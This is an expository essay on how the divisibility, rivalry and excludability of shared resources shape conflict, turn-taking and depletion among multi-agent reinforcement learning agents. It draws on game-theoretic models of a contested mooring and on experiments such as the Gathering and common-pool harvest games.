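# How the divisibility of contested resources affects whether learning agents cooperate

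## Kinds of resource and the agents that contest them

A lake full of fish, a single mooring and a walled orchard can each attract more users than they can satisfy, but the users face different problems. Anyone with a boat can fish the lake, and every fish one crew lands is one the others can't catch. But the catch is easy to divide, so ten crews can take a tenth each. The mooring holds one boat at a time and can't be divided, but two boats can use it on alternate nights. The orchard has plenty of apples but only one gate, so whoever controls the gate decides who gets the apples.

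Artificial agents meet the same kinds of resource in simulated worlds, where they learn by trial and error to collect as much as they can. Some groups use up the resource. Others fight over it, settle into separate territories, take turns, or let one agent take everything. Three properties of the resource affect which of these outcomes a group learns: whether one agent's use leaves less for the rest, whether an agent can keep others out, and whether the agents can split it.

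### Rivalry and excludability

*Rivalry*, or subtractability, means that what one agent uses is no longer available to others. *Excludability* is how cheaply an agent can keep others from using the resource. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the two properties to compare the simulated worlds in which researchers train learning agents. Their illustrations are homely. A hamburger is rival because nobody can eat it twice. A locked door keeps strangers away from the things in a house, whereas keeping them away from the fish in a harbour would take something like a naval blockade. Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of resource, in a table that Johanson and colleagues adapted from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom:

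| | Exclusion is feasible | Exclusion is not feasible |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private goods (housing, the walled orchard) | Common-pool resources (fisheries, grazing land) |
| **Not rival** | Club goods (a cable TV channel) | Public goods (national defence, clean air) |

The lake is a common-pool resource and the orchard is a private good. The mooring could be either, depending on whether anybody guards it.

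Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, defines a common-pool resource as one large enough to make exclusion costly, though not impossible. Rayamajhee and Paniagua (2021), in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*, argue that excludability and rivalry are matters of degree and depend on technology and institutions, so a good can move from one category to another when, for example, a better lock is invented. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, give the example of a fence that shuts out all agents but one, which turns a common-pool resource into a private good. The designer of a simulated world can do the same by adding a wall, without changing the resource itself.

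Ostrom also separates a resource *system*, such as a fishing ground or a parking garage, from the *units* that people take out of it, such as tons of fish or filled parking spaces. Many crews use the same ground, but no two crews land the same fish. Water can likewise be both a common-pool resource and a public good. Johanson and colleagues list clean drinking water as a common-pool resource, because the litres that one village drinks are gone. A clean river is a textbook public good, because its cleanliness benefits everyone along the bank, including those who never helped to clean it. Researchers have simulated both kinds of problem. In the harvest game, agents collect apples from a shared stock that regrows. In the cleaning game, apples grow only while somebody goes off to clean the water.

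### Divisibility, and three ways to divide

The fourfold table puts the lake and an unguarded mooring in the same category because both are rival and open to everyone. But crews can divide a catch among themselves, and they can't do the same with a berth on any given night. The two resources differ in *divisibility*, which is how far claimants can split a resource among themselves without destroying its value.

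Whether a resource is indivisible depends on how division affects its value. Young (1994) points out in *Dividing the Indivisible* that people can divide almost anything if they do not mind what happens to it. Two heirs could cut a Picasso in half, but we call the painting indivisible because it would lose much of its worth.

Claimants can divide a resource by quantity, by place or by time. Dividing by quantity gives each claimant a number of tons, litres or apples, dividing by place gives each an area and whatever is in it, and dividing by time gives each the whole resource for a while. Ostrom lists quantity, timing and location among the things that rules for a shared resource regulate. A resource may suit one kind of division but not another. A lake fishery could use catch quotas, separate bays or alternate days, although separate bays do little good if the fish that one crew spares swim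 into the next crew's water. Claimants can divide the mooring only by time, and the same is true of the Picasso, which the heirs can hang in one apartment this month and in the other the next.

Young lists further options for the heirs: toss a coin, sell the painting and split the money, compensate whoever goes without, hold it in common, give it away, or award it to the heir with the strongest claim. Most of these divide rights or money and leave the object whole. Young recommends the same approach for much larger resources, such as the atmosphere, which countries can share out as emissions permits. Divisibility therefore depends partly on institutions, as excludability does, and agents without currency or contracts have fewer ways to divide a resource.

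How divisible a resource is also depends on the size of its smallest useful unit compared with the amount available and the number of claimants. In the harvest game, a single apple is indivisible because it goes whole to whichever agent reaches it first, but a field of several hundred apples is almost perfectly divisible. A harbour with forty moorings and twenty boats is also divisible for practical purposes.

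Divisibility and excludability vary independently. Among rival resources, the lake and the orchard are both divisible, but the orchard is easier to close off. The Picasso behind a locked door and the unguarded mooring are both indivisible, but only the Picasso is easy to close off. A radio frequency is much like the mooring, since anyone with a transmitter can disrupt it for everyone. A lock on the mooring would make it excludable, but it would still hold only one boat.

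An experimenter could therefore change either divisibility or excludability while holding the other fixed. Researchers have changed excludability alone, but no experiment seems to have done the same for divisibility, so much of the evidence about it comes from comparing games that also differ in other ways.

### Agents that learn from reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent improves by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. It picks actions using a rule called its *policy*, and it learns by changing that policy to increase its total reward over time. In the harvest game of Perolat and colleagues, an agent sees a patch of the map reaching 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam. The beam *tags* another agent, which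 removes that agent from play for 25 steps. Apples bring reward. Tagging brings none directly, but it temporarily leaves fewer agents competing for the apples.

Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now has weight γ to the power t. Agent i tries to maximise the expected discounted sum of its own rewards:

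$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r^i_t\right]$$

Perolat and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so a reward 69 steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than one per cent as much. Episodes last 1,000 steps. An agent that could strip its surroundings early in an episode therefore gives little weight to the second half, when nothing would be left to collect.

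The learning rule itself is short. Perolat and colleagues used Q-learning, as did Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. A neural network holds an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. The agent acts, collects reward r and lands in a new situation s′. It then moves the old estimate some way towards what it has just found out:

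$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to explore. In both studies the share of random actions fell from 100 per cent at the start of training to 10 per cent.

Researchers usually model several agents in one world as a *Markov game*. The state records where everything is, including every agent and every apple. All agents act at once, and their joint action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward each agent gets. The game is called "Markov" because earlier history adds nothing to these predictions once the current state is known. Each agent typically sees only part of the state. A Markov game with just one state is an ordinary payoff table from a game theory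 textbook.

An *independent learner* is an agent that learns from its own rewards alone and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Johanson and colleagues, for instance, trained 16 agents that shared no parameters and learned only from their own experience. Leibo and colleagues call independent learning a kind of bounded rationality because the agents never reason about what the others are learning.

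Each agent has to learn while the others are learning too. Suppose one agent discovers that the eastern corner of the field is quiet and learns to go there. As other agents discover it, the corner fills up, and a policy that used to bring high returns now brings low ones, although neither the policy nor the field has changed. By the time the first agent has learned to go west, the others may be heading west too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states the problem formally: an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays fixed, so the convergence guarantees for a single learner in a stable world no longer hold.

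Recent work reports such problems in practice. The independent learners in *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) settled too early on mediocre strategies and later got worse. According to *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), independent learning often drives agents towards greed and mutual defection unless somebody modifies the rewards or incentives. These failures would count against independent learning if the aim were to build the best possible agents. But Leibo and colleagues wanted to find out what social effects emerge when each agent follows a given learning rule, so the moving target belongs in their model, since real learners face one too.

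### Social dilemmas

A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Leibo and colleagues make this exact for two players who can each cooperate or defect. Write R for what each gets when both cooperate and P for what each gets when both defect. When one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker). The game is a social dilemma if

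$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S, \qquad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S.$$

The first two conditions make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection and better than cooperating with a defector. The third rules out games in which a pair would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other. The last gives agents a motive to defect, which is greed if T > R and fear if P > S.

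Both motives are present in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. The formal definition requires only one of the motives, which makes it wider than the informal one. In Stag Hunt (R = 4, P = 1, T = 3, S = 0), a player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator, but a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too.

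In a simulated world, no single action means "cooperate", so Leibo and colleagues apply the labels to whole policies. In a two-player apple-gathering game, they measured how often an agent fired its beam while both agents were in play, and counted low-aggression policies as cooperative and high-aggression ones as defecting. They then played policies of each type against one another and used the average returns as the payoffs R, P, S and T. If these payoffs satisfy the inequalities, the Markov game is a *sequential social dilemma*. The experimenter chooses the cut-off points, and policies between them get neither label. Researchers still build on this framework. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) describes sequential social dilemmas as partially observable Markov games with discounted payoffs, in nearly the same notation.

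Social dilemmas cluster in the right-hand column of the resource table, where it is hard to exclude others. A fishing crew keeps every extra ton it lands but shares the damage to the stock with other crews. A villager who cleans the river does all the work, and everyone who uses the river benefits. The dilemma may disappear when exclusion is easy. For example, the fruit market that Johanson and colleagues built trades private goods, and they state that it is not a social dilemma.

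The column is not a rule, though. Ostrom objects to treating every common-pool resource as a Prisoner's Dilemma. The fishers of Alanya, on the Turkish coast, work sites of unequal quality, and their problem is an assignment game over who gets which site.

### Four measures of how a group fares

One agent's rewards are a poor measure of how the group is doing, because that agent may be earning a lot only while eleven others are in time-out. Perolat and colleagues therefore defined four measures for a group of N agents over an episode of T steps, where $R^i$ is the sum of agent i's rewards in the episode and 𝔼 again stands for an average.

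*Efficiency* is the group's total reward per step:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right]$$

They describe this as an average over players, but their formula sums over players and divides only by time. A larger group can therefore score higher without any member doing better.

*Equality* is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. If W is the total reward of the whole group in the episode, then

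$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{2NW}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left|R^i - R^j\right|$$

For example, two boats might compete for a mooring over 40 nights, with a reward of 1 for each night on the buoy. If one boat gets 30 nights and the other gets 10, the double sum counts the gap of 20 once in each direction, which makes 40. The denominator is 2 × 2 × 40 = 160, so equality is 1 − 40/160 = 0.75.

If the boats alternated strictly, each would get 20 nights and the score would be 1. If one boat took every night, the score would be 0.5. With N agents and no negative rewards, the minimum is 1/N, so 0.5 is the worst possible score for a pair but a fairly good one for a group of twelve, whose minimum is about 0.08. The score also depends on the length of the episode. If the boats swapped the mooring every 40 nights, each 40-night episode would score 0.5, although neither boat would be worse off over the long run.

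*Sustainability* is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r^i_t > 0\right]$$

In a 1,000-step episode, agents that harvest at a steady rate throughout score about 500. If they harvest steadily but exhaust the stock by step 200, they score about 100. The measure suits resources that agents can deplete. Agents do not deplete a mooring by using it, so a score of about 500 there is not evidence of restraint.

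*Peace* is the average number of agents in play at any moment, that is, not in time-out after a tag:

$$P = N - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} k_t\right]$$

Here $k_t$ is the number of agents in time-out at step t. Twelve agents that never tag one another score 12, and if three are in time-out on average, the score is 9. The formula counts only time lost to tagging, so two boats that rammed each other at the buoy every night but never fired a beam would still get the maximum peace score.

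## How divisibility changes the incentives

Suppose two boats want the same mooring every night. If only one claims it, that boat gets a night's shelter worth V and the other gets nothing. If neither claims it, the mooring stands empty. If both claim it, each gets sV, where s measures how well the mooring keeps its value under a double claim.

| One boat's payoff | The other claims | The other yields |
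|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | sV | V |
| **Yield** | 0 | 0 |

The game is only an illustration. Its two boats are identical, choose simultaneously, and can each see what the other did on earlier nights. The game repeats every night forever, with a discount factor of γ per night.

In this game, s is an imperfect proxy for divisibility. A low s may mean that the prize can't be split, or that it could be split well enough but the claimants break it while fighting over it.

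### Sharing, wasting and colliding

When s = 1/2, splitting wastes nothing. Each boat should claim regardless of what the other does, so both claim and each gets half. They need no agreement or memory of earlier nights.

For s between 0 and 1/2, claiming is still the better choice whatever the other agent does. It earns sV instead of 0 if the other agent claims, and V instead of 0 if it doesn't. But two claimants now waste part of the prize. At s = 0.25, they get a quarter each and destroy the other half. They would do better to alternate, which gives each V every second night, or V/2 on average.

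Will they stick to it? The boat that might cheat is the one whose turn it is to stay away. If it does stay away, it gets nothing tonight, V tomorrow, nothing the night after, and so on. If it claims tonight, suppose the other boat responds by claiming every night from then on, so that both get sV for ever. Staying away is at least as good when

$$\frac{\gamma V}{1-\gamma^2} \;\ge\; \frac{sV}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \gamma \ge \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

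The boats need less patience to take turns when doing so would save more of the prize. At s = 0.25, the threshold is only 1/3. At s = 0.45, it rises to about 0.82, but taking turns would save only a tenth of the prize.

For s below 0, a double claim is a *collision* that leaves both boats worse off than if they had stayed at home. A boat no longer gains by claiming when the other is certain to claim. The one-night game has two equilibria in which neither boat can gain by changing its own choice: the first boat claims and the second yields, or the reverse. Alternation switches between these equilibria, so neither boat has a reason to cheat at any discount factor, even if it cares only about tonight. The boats still have to agree on who goes first.

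Without such an agreement there is a third equilibrium, in which both boats choose at random. If the other boat claims with probability q, claiming brings qsV + (1 − q)V on average and yielding brings 0. The two are equal when

$$q = \frac{1}{1-s}.$$

At s = −0.5, each boat claims the mooring on two nights in three. Both claim it and collide on 4/9 of nights, neither claims it on 1/9, and one boat uses it alone on the remaining 4/9. The damage from collisions cancels the benefit of using the mooring, so each boat's average payoff is zero.

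This is not a social dilemma in Leibo and colleagues' strict sense, because mutual restraint leaves the prize unused and so is no better than taking turns at exploiting one another. Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues use the opposite condition in *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*. They conjecture that players of a repeated two-player game tend to alternate when the two unequal payoffs total more than twice what each player gets from the better of the two symmetric outcomes. For the mooring that means V > 2sV, or s < 1/2, so by their criterion any loss from splitting is enough to favour turns.

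### Agreeing who goes first

In *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, Lau and Mui (2012) describe how two players who can't communicate might start taking turns. Each chooses at random until their choices differ. From then on, each copies what the other did in the previous round, so they strictly alternate. If either player breaks the pattern, both go back to choosing at random.

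They proved that this strategy is an equilibrium at any discount factor if yielding to a claimant gives a higher payoff than clashing with one. If clashing gives the higher payoff, the discount factor must exceed (t − l)/(h − t), where h is the payoff on a good turn, l the payoff on a bad turn and t the payoff from a clash. With the mooring's payoffs, this threshold is s/(1 − s), the same as before, although the punishment is milder than claiming for ever.

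Their formulas also give the probability that each boat claims while both are still choosing at random, and the average wait follows from that probability. The table below shows the results for the mooring game with γ = 0.9. Its last column compares each boat's expected total with what it would get if the two shared the full value equally from the first night.

| s | Chance of claiming | Night on which turns begin, on average | Share of the best equal outcome |
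|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 2.8 | 92% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 86% |
| −5 | 0.24 | 2.8 | 72% |

More harmful collisions don't reliably make agreement slower or faster. The wait is shortest in the middle row. When a collision does little harm, both boats push for the first turn and keep colliding at the buoy, but when it does severe harm, both hang back and the mooring stays empty.

Lau and Mui found a similarly surprising result when they varied the degree of conflict, their term for the ratio of the good turn's payoff to the bad turn's. A higher ratio always lengthens the struggle when clashing beats yielding, but it can shorten it in *chicken*, a game in which yielding beats clashing and mutual yielding pays more than yielding alone. In their example, with γ = 0.6, the average wait falls slightly, from 2.2 rounds at a ratio of 2 to 2.0 at a ratio of 4, then gradually rises again.

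Short turns also help. Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, studied the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to go out together but one prefers the ballet and the other the football. They proved that when the players alternate getting their way for m rounds at a time, m = 1 gives the highest payoff. The mooring example shows why. With γ = 0.9, going first rather than second is worth about half of V if turns last one night but nearly five times V if they last ten, so both boats fight harder for the first turn when turns are longer.

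Taking turns can still be worthwhile when a resource can be split without loss. Lau and Mui borrow a game from Ostrom and colleagues in which two crews choose between a good fishing spot and a bad one, and crews that pick the same spot share its catch equally. Suppose the spots are worth 10 and 4. If both crews fish the good spot, they get 5 each and sharing wastes nothing, but nobody fishes the bad spot. If they split up and swap places each day, they average 7 each, because they are taking turns at exclusive use of the better spot instead of dividing its catch. This arrangement is stable if the discount factor is at least 0.2. If the bad spot were worth more than 5, a crew would prefer it to half of the good one, and the arrangement would be stable at any discount factor.

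### A stock that agents can split and also exhaust

The mooring is there again every night whatever the boats do. A fish stock isn't, and this changes the problem that divisibility leaves behind.

In a simple example, a shared stock starts at 10 units. Each round, harvesters take some of it, and whatever they leave doubles, up to a maximum of 10. They can take 5 units in total every round indefinitely, because the remaining 5 double back to 10. If N harvesters share equally, each gets 5/N per round.

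Under the model's assumptions, units are perfectly divisible and equally valuable, and harvesting costs nothing. All harvesters act at once, each can take any amount available in a round, and an empty stock never recovers. If together they try to take more than the stock holds, they split the stock equally. If any of them overharvests without emptying the stock, everyone takes as much as possible in the next round.

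Consider one harvester who decides to cheat while the others take their usual 5/N. They leave 5 + 5/N, and the cheat takes the lot. That is the most profitable way to cheat, because the others would seize most of anything it spared. Restraint is at least as good when

$$\frac{5/N}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 5+\frac{5}{N}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \gamma \ge \frac{N}{N+1}.$$

Two harvesters need a discount factor of 2/3, five need 5/6 and twelve need 12/13, or about 0.92. Each extra harvester reduces everyone's share of future harvests, while a cheat can still take more than 5 units.

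If the stock is divided into N private plots of 10/N units each, with the same doubling rule, each owner can take 5/N every round forever or strip the plot for 10/N today. Waiting is at least as good when 1/(1 − γ) ≥ 2, so the threshold is γ = 1/2 for any N, and no owner has to consider what the others do. Dividing the stock preserves it when sharing would not if γ lies between 1/2 and N/(N + 1). Below 1/2, even private owners strip their plots, and above N/(N + 1), the group could preserve the stock without dividing it.

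Whether a discount factor meets these thresholds depends on how long a round lasts. Perolat and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step in the harvest game. If a stock took 50 steps to double, the discount factor per doubling would be 0.99 to the power 50, or about 0.61. Two harvesters sharing the stock would then fall short of their threshold, while the owner of a private plot would still exceed 1/2. This example shows why the length of a round matters, but it doesn't predict what happens in the harvest game, where the stock regrows by a different rule.

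Two harvesters could also take turns, each taking 5 units on alternate rounds. This is slightly harder to sustain than sharing every round. The harvester whose turn it is can take all 10 units at once, and the threshold rises from 2/3 to about 0.71. Taking turns helps agents cooperate when a prize can't be split, but with a divisible stock it only makes each harvester wait longer between harvests.

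Divisibility settles how to share a fish stock, but not how many fish to leave in it. The stock is equally divisible with or without fences. Fences change only whether agents can keep others out, and they work only if the fish stay inside them.

### Coins, payments and first possession

An indivisible prize gives claimants less to work with, but they have more options than strict alternation.

They could toss a coin each night and let the winner have the mooring. When s is below 0, the loser has no reason to claim it too, since the winner will claim it and a collision is worse than getting nothing. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which everyone bases their choice on a shared signal and nobody gains by ignoring it. Any public signal that favours the two boats equally often works. At s = −0.5, a shared coin raises each boat's average payoff from 0 to V/2.

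When s is between 0 and 1/2, the coin alone isn't enough, because the loser can claim anyway and collect sV. The threat of mutual claiming can deter this if γ is at least 2s. At s = 0.25, the lottery therefore requires a γ of at least 1/2, compared with 1/3 for alternation, because a boat that yields under alternation is sure of the mooring tomorrow, whereas a boat that loses a toss has only an even chance of getting it.

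The boats don't need to be patient if one can pay the other. The boat that takes the mooring pays the other to stay away. The other accepts anything above sV, and the payer gains as long as it pays less than (1 − s)V. At s = 0.25, both boats gain from any payment between 0.25V and 0.75V. This works even if they never meet again, but they need a currency and some way to ensure that the payer pays and the other boat leaves.

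A fourth method uses an existing fact, namely who arrived first. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) studied how natural selection would shape animals that contest a prize. In their hawk–dove game, each animal either escalates or merely displays. The prize is worth V, and an injury reduces an animal's payoff by D. If both escalate, each averages (V − D)/2. If only one escalates, it gets V and the other gets 0. If both display, each has an even chance of winning the prize without injury, so each averages V/2. If D is greater than V, the stable outcome is to escalate with probability V/D.

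This is close to the mooring game with s below 0, except that two doves still use the prize. Because of this difference, when D is twice V, hawks and doves escalate half the time, while boats facing the same loss from a collision claim the mooring two nights in three.

Maynard Smith and Parker then let the animals notice which of them discovered the prize. The random strategy is no longer stable. A population can settle on "escalate if you discovered it, retreat if you came late", and a lone deviant does worse than everybody else. Later writers call this strategy *bourgeois*. It works even when the animals are equally strong and want the prize equally. *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* extends the result to contests in which an individual is the owner more or less than half the time. The rule stays stable as long as the chance of being the owner isn't zero.

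The reverse rule, under which the discoverer gives way to the latecomer, is just as stable. Maynard Smith and Parker argue that small real differences between the two sides usually decide which rule evolves. If owners have more to lose, say because they have already built a nest, a population that starts out ignoring ownership evolves towards respect for owners. They also found that fights return when animals have imperfect information about their roles. Similarly, two boats that each believe they arrived first will both claim.

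Whether first possession is fair depends on how often the resource becomes available. If the boats race for the mooring each night and win equally often, each gets V/2 on average. But if the first boat to take the mooring keeps it permanently, the rule produces a *monopoly*, in which one agent always gets the resource and the others yield.

The monopoly is wasteful as well as unequal, even though someone uses the mooring every night once the monopoly is established. In *Symmetric Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation*, Cigler and Faltings (2021) compared a "bourgeois" convention, in which agents keep the first allocation they reach, with a "market" convention, in which they pay for use and follow a shared signal that lets them alternate. For each convention, they divided the best total payoff that any strategies could achieve by the convention's expected total payoff. This ratio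 is infinite for the bourgeois convention and lower for the market convention.

The mooring game shows how an infinite ratio can arise. Suppose s = −0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the first boat to claim alone keeps the berth for ever. Until then, each boat claims with probability 0.95 each night. The contest lasts 11 nights on average, and the expected damage cancels the value of the prize, so each boat's expected payoff at the start is zero. If the boats alternate instead, they take only two nights to get started, because a single night is not worth as long a fight as a permanent berth, and they preserve 86 per cent of the best equal outcome.

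### Whether indivisibility explains conflict

Political scientists have argued over a similar question about wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that because war destroys things, two rational states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In his example, two people bargain over $100, and each can instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so any split that gives each person more than $30 leaves both better off.

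The argument assumes that the two sides can split the money. If the prize is instead a painting worth $100 to each, the only simple outcome is that one side gets it. The other gets nothing, and would rather fight for an expected $30. Fearon accepts that indivisibility could explain a war, but he doubts that it often does. States can pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They can trade a concession on one issue for one on another. They can also take turns or use lotteries, which Mafia families apparently used to allocate construction contracts.

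Fearon's best example in support of his doubts is the Franco-Prussian War, which grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Nobody tried any of these arrangements there. The two candidates could in principle have alternated, but that would have broken so many norms that it was unworkable at home. Fearon concludes that domestic politics, rather than the thing in dispute, usually makes such issues indivisible.

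Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war. Suppose state A would win a war over an indivisible territory with probability p, and fighting would destroy a fraction d of the territory's value. A's expected payoff from war is then p(1 − d), and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d). A lottery with the same odds gives them expected payoffs of p and 1 − p, so both prefer it to war even though the territory can't be divided. The problem is that the loser of the lottery gets nothing and can still fight. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of going to court but is of little use if the loser can go to court anyway.

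The mooring game suggests that Powell is right about part of the range. Fearon's painting corresponds to s = 0.3, where the loser of a coin toss gains by breaking the agreement. Both states prefer the deal but can't bind themselves to it. But if a clash is worse than yielding, so that s is below 0, the loser keeps the agreement without any promise. The claimants instead lack a way to settle on one of several stable arrangements. Powell discusses this possibility, which he credits to Fearon, in a footnote and calls it at best a weak explanation without a convincing theory of which equilibrium people choose. That objection has less force for learning agents, because an experimenter can observe which equilibrium they reach.

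Powell's emphasis on commitment also matters for turn-taking, which assumes that having the prize tonight doesn't make a boat stronger tomorrow. A crew that used its first night to fit a lock would have little reason to hand over the mooring on the second. Powell shows that bargains between states break down when power shifts quickly and the shift is worth more than the value peace would save. For example, if fighting destroys a fifth of the prize's value and the states are very patient, a declining state prefers to fight at once when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

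Fearon's doubts about indivisibility as a cause of conflict apply only partly to artificial agents. Each of his remedies requires either cash, a second issue to trade, a trusted lottery or a memory of whose turn it is. Governments have all of these to some degree. An independent learner in a simulated harbour may have no money, no shared coin to flip, and no way to make a contract unless a designer supplies one. Splitting a freely divisible resource requires none of these. Indivisibility could therefore explain a good deal of conflict among such agents, because it removes the only settlement they can reach without help.

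### Stable patterns that learners may not find

Agents won't necessarily reach an equilibrium, a pattern that none of them wants to leave. At the mooring with s below 0, alternation and a monopoly by either boat are both stable. The monopoly is stable because a boat whose rival always claims can only hurt itself by claiming too. It is also simpler to learn, since "always claim" and "always yield" require no memory, whereas an agent can't alternate on purpose unless it can tell whose turn it was last night.

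Exploration also makes alternation harder to sustain. Suppose each boat still acts at random 10 per cent of the time, as the Q-learners described earlier did at the end of training. With two actions, half of those random choices would be wrong, so each boat would err on one night in twenty. The chance that at least one boat errs within ten nights is about 64 per cent. If an error triggered permanent mutual claiming, alternation would usually end within a fortnight. Lau and Mui's strategy is less fragile, since an error only sends the boats back to choosing at random.

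Learning can also determine which convention agents adopt when theory ranks the options equally. Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, simulated agents that played hawk–dove games as hosts and as visitors. In every round, each agent chose another to visit. Agents learned whom to visit and, separately, how to behave in each role, by giving more weight to choices that had worked well. When agents visited one another at random and the payoffs were symmetric, half the runs ended with hosts playing hawk, as the bourgeois rule requires, and half with the reverse.

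Once the agents could learn whom to visit, the reverse rule, in which visitors are aggressive and hosts give way, became much more common. A host that tends to yield attracts visitors, who learn that aggression works. The reverse rule remained common even when the payoffs moderately favoured respect for the host. Foley and colleagues conclude that territorial behaviour in nature probably isn't just a convention. They also report that no run settled on the random equilibrium.

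Those agents could use their roles as host and visitor as a cue. Two boats that arrive at the same moment have no such cue, so they have to base their turns on past play. In *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested independent Q-learners on this kind of contest. The agents raced for a jar of honey that was worth nothing to anyone if they all reached it together. Perfect alternation is an equilibrium of the simplest two-agent version, in which each agent makes one choice per round. In the race itself, however, one learner in each pair ended up monopolizing the honey, and groups of three or more took turns less well than agents moving at random.

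## Harvesting a shared stock that is open to everyone

Learning agents fight over a field of apples even though it is easier to share than a jar of honey. If the apples regrow from a shared stock, the agents can also destroy the supply.

### Scarcity and fighting

Leibo and colleagues used Gathering, a two-player game about collecting apples, to study fighting separately from depletion. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and reappears a fixed number of steps after a player takes it, however few are left, so players can't exhaust the supply. Players can also fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a player from the game for a while, with no direct reward or penalty for either player.

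The experimenters varied how long apples took to return and how long a tagged player stayed out, and trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or time-outs were longer. The experimenters call the length of the time-out the "cost of conflict", though it falls mostly on the tagged player. A longer time-out gives the player who fired more time alone with the apples. When apples return faster than one player can pick them, a rival doesn't reduce that player's harvest, so the player has no reason to fire.

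A slow supply makes apples scarcer and also leaves fewer of them on the map at a time, which makes the resource less divisible. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of scarcity from the effect of divisibility.

Agents with a higher discount factor tagged more, because the benefit of tagging comes only later, once the rival is gone. Patience could help the boats at the mooring cooperate, but in Gathering it made attacking more worthwhile. Agents with larger neural networks also tagged more, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Two agents that kept tagging each other roughly took turns, each getting spells alone with the apples, whereas an agent that never tagged back got none.

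### A stock that collapses and recovers

Perolat and colleagues made the supply depend on what the agents left behind. Twelve agents roamed an open map, and an empty apple site could regrow its apple at each step. The chance of regrowth depended on how many apples lay within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no regrowth |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
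| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

The waiting times hold only while the number of nearby apples stays the same. If agents strip a whole patch, nothing grows there again until the map resets at the end of the episode.

An agent trained alone on a small map learned to harvest almost optimally, so the learning rule can work even when the stock regrows. When twelve agents learned at the same time, their behavior went through three phases.

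At first the agents moved at random and picked apples as they came across them. Apples stayed plentiful, and the group's total reward was close to the highest it ever reached. Tagging brought no benefit, so the agents soon gave it up. They also learned to head for the densest patches, and from about episode 900 they harvested too fast for the stock to recover. At the worst point, the apples ran out about 500 steps into an episode, and agents collected less than half as many as when they acted at random.

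The recovery began at about episode 1,500. Agents found that when apples were very scarce, tagging a rival left more for themselves. They then started tagging one another even when apples were more plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

Conflict let the stock recover because an agent in time-out can't eat. If each of the twelve agents spent one 25-step time-out in every 50 steps, an average of only six would be harvesting at any moment, and a field that twelve would strip might support six. Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam. Those agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and their final sustainability score was considerably lower.

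In another test, the experimenters mixed taggers and non-taggers in different proportions and compared their returns. With agents from early in training, each switch from tagging to not tagging lowered everyone else's returns. That fits the explanation, since every tagger reduced the pressure on the apples. With agents from episode 3,000, tagging was the better choice for an individual whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium had everyone tagging. But the group as a whole did best with seven non-taggers, so the agents, having partly escaped a dilemma over harvesting, now faced one over tagging.

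### Whether the recovery is cooperation

Later accounts of this recovery conflict. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, write that agents in the last phase adopt more sustainable strategies that balance immediate reward against preserving the commons. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors rather than to voluntary restraint.

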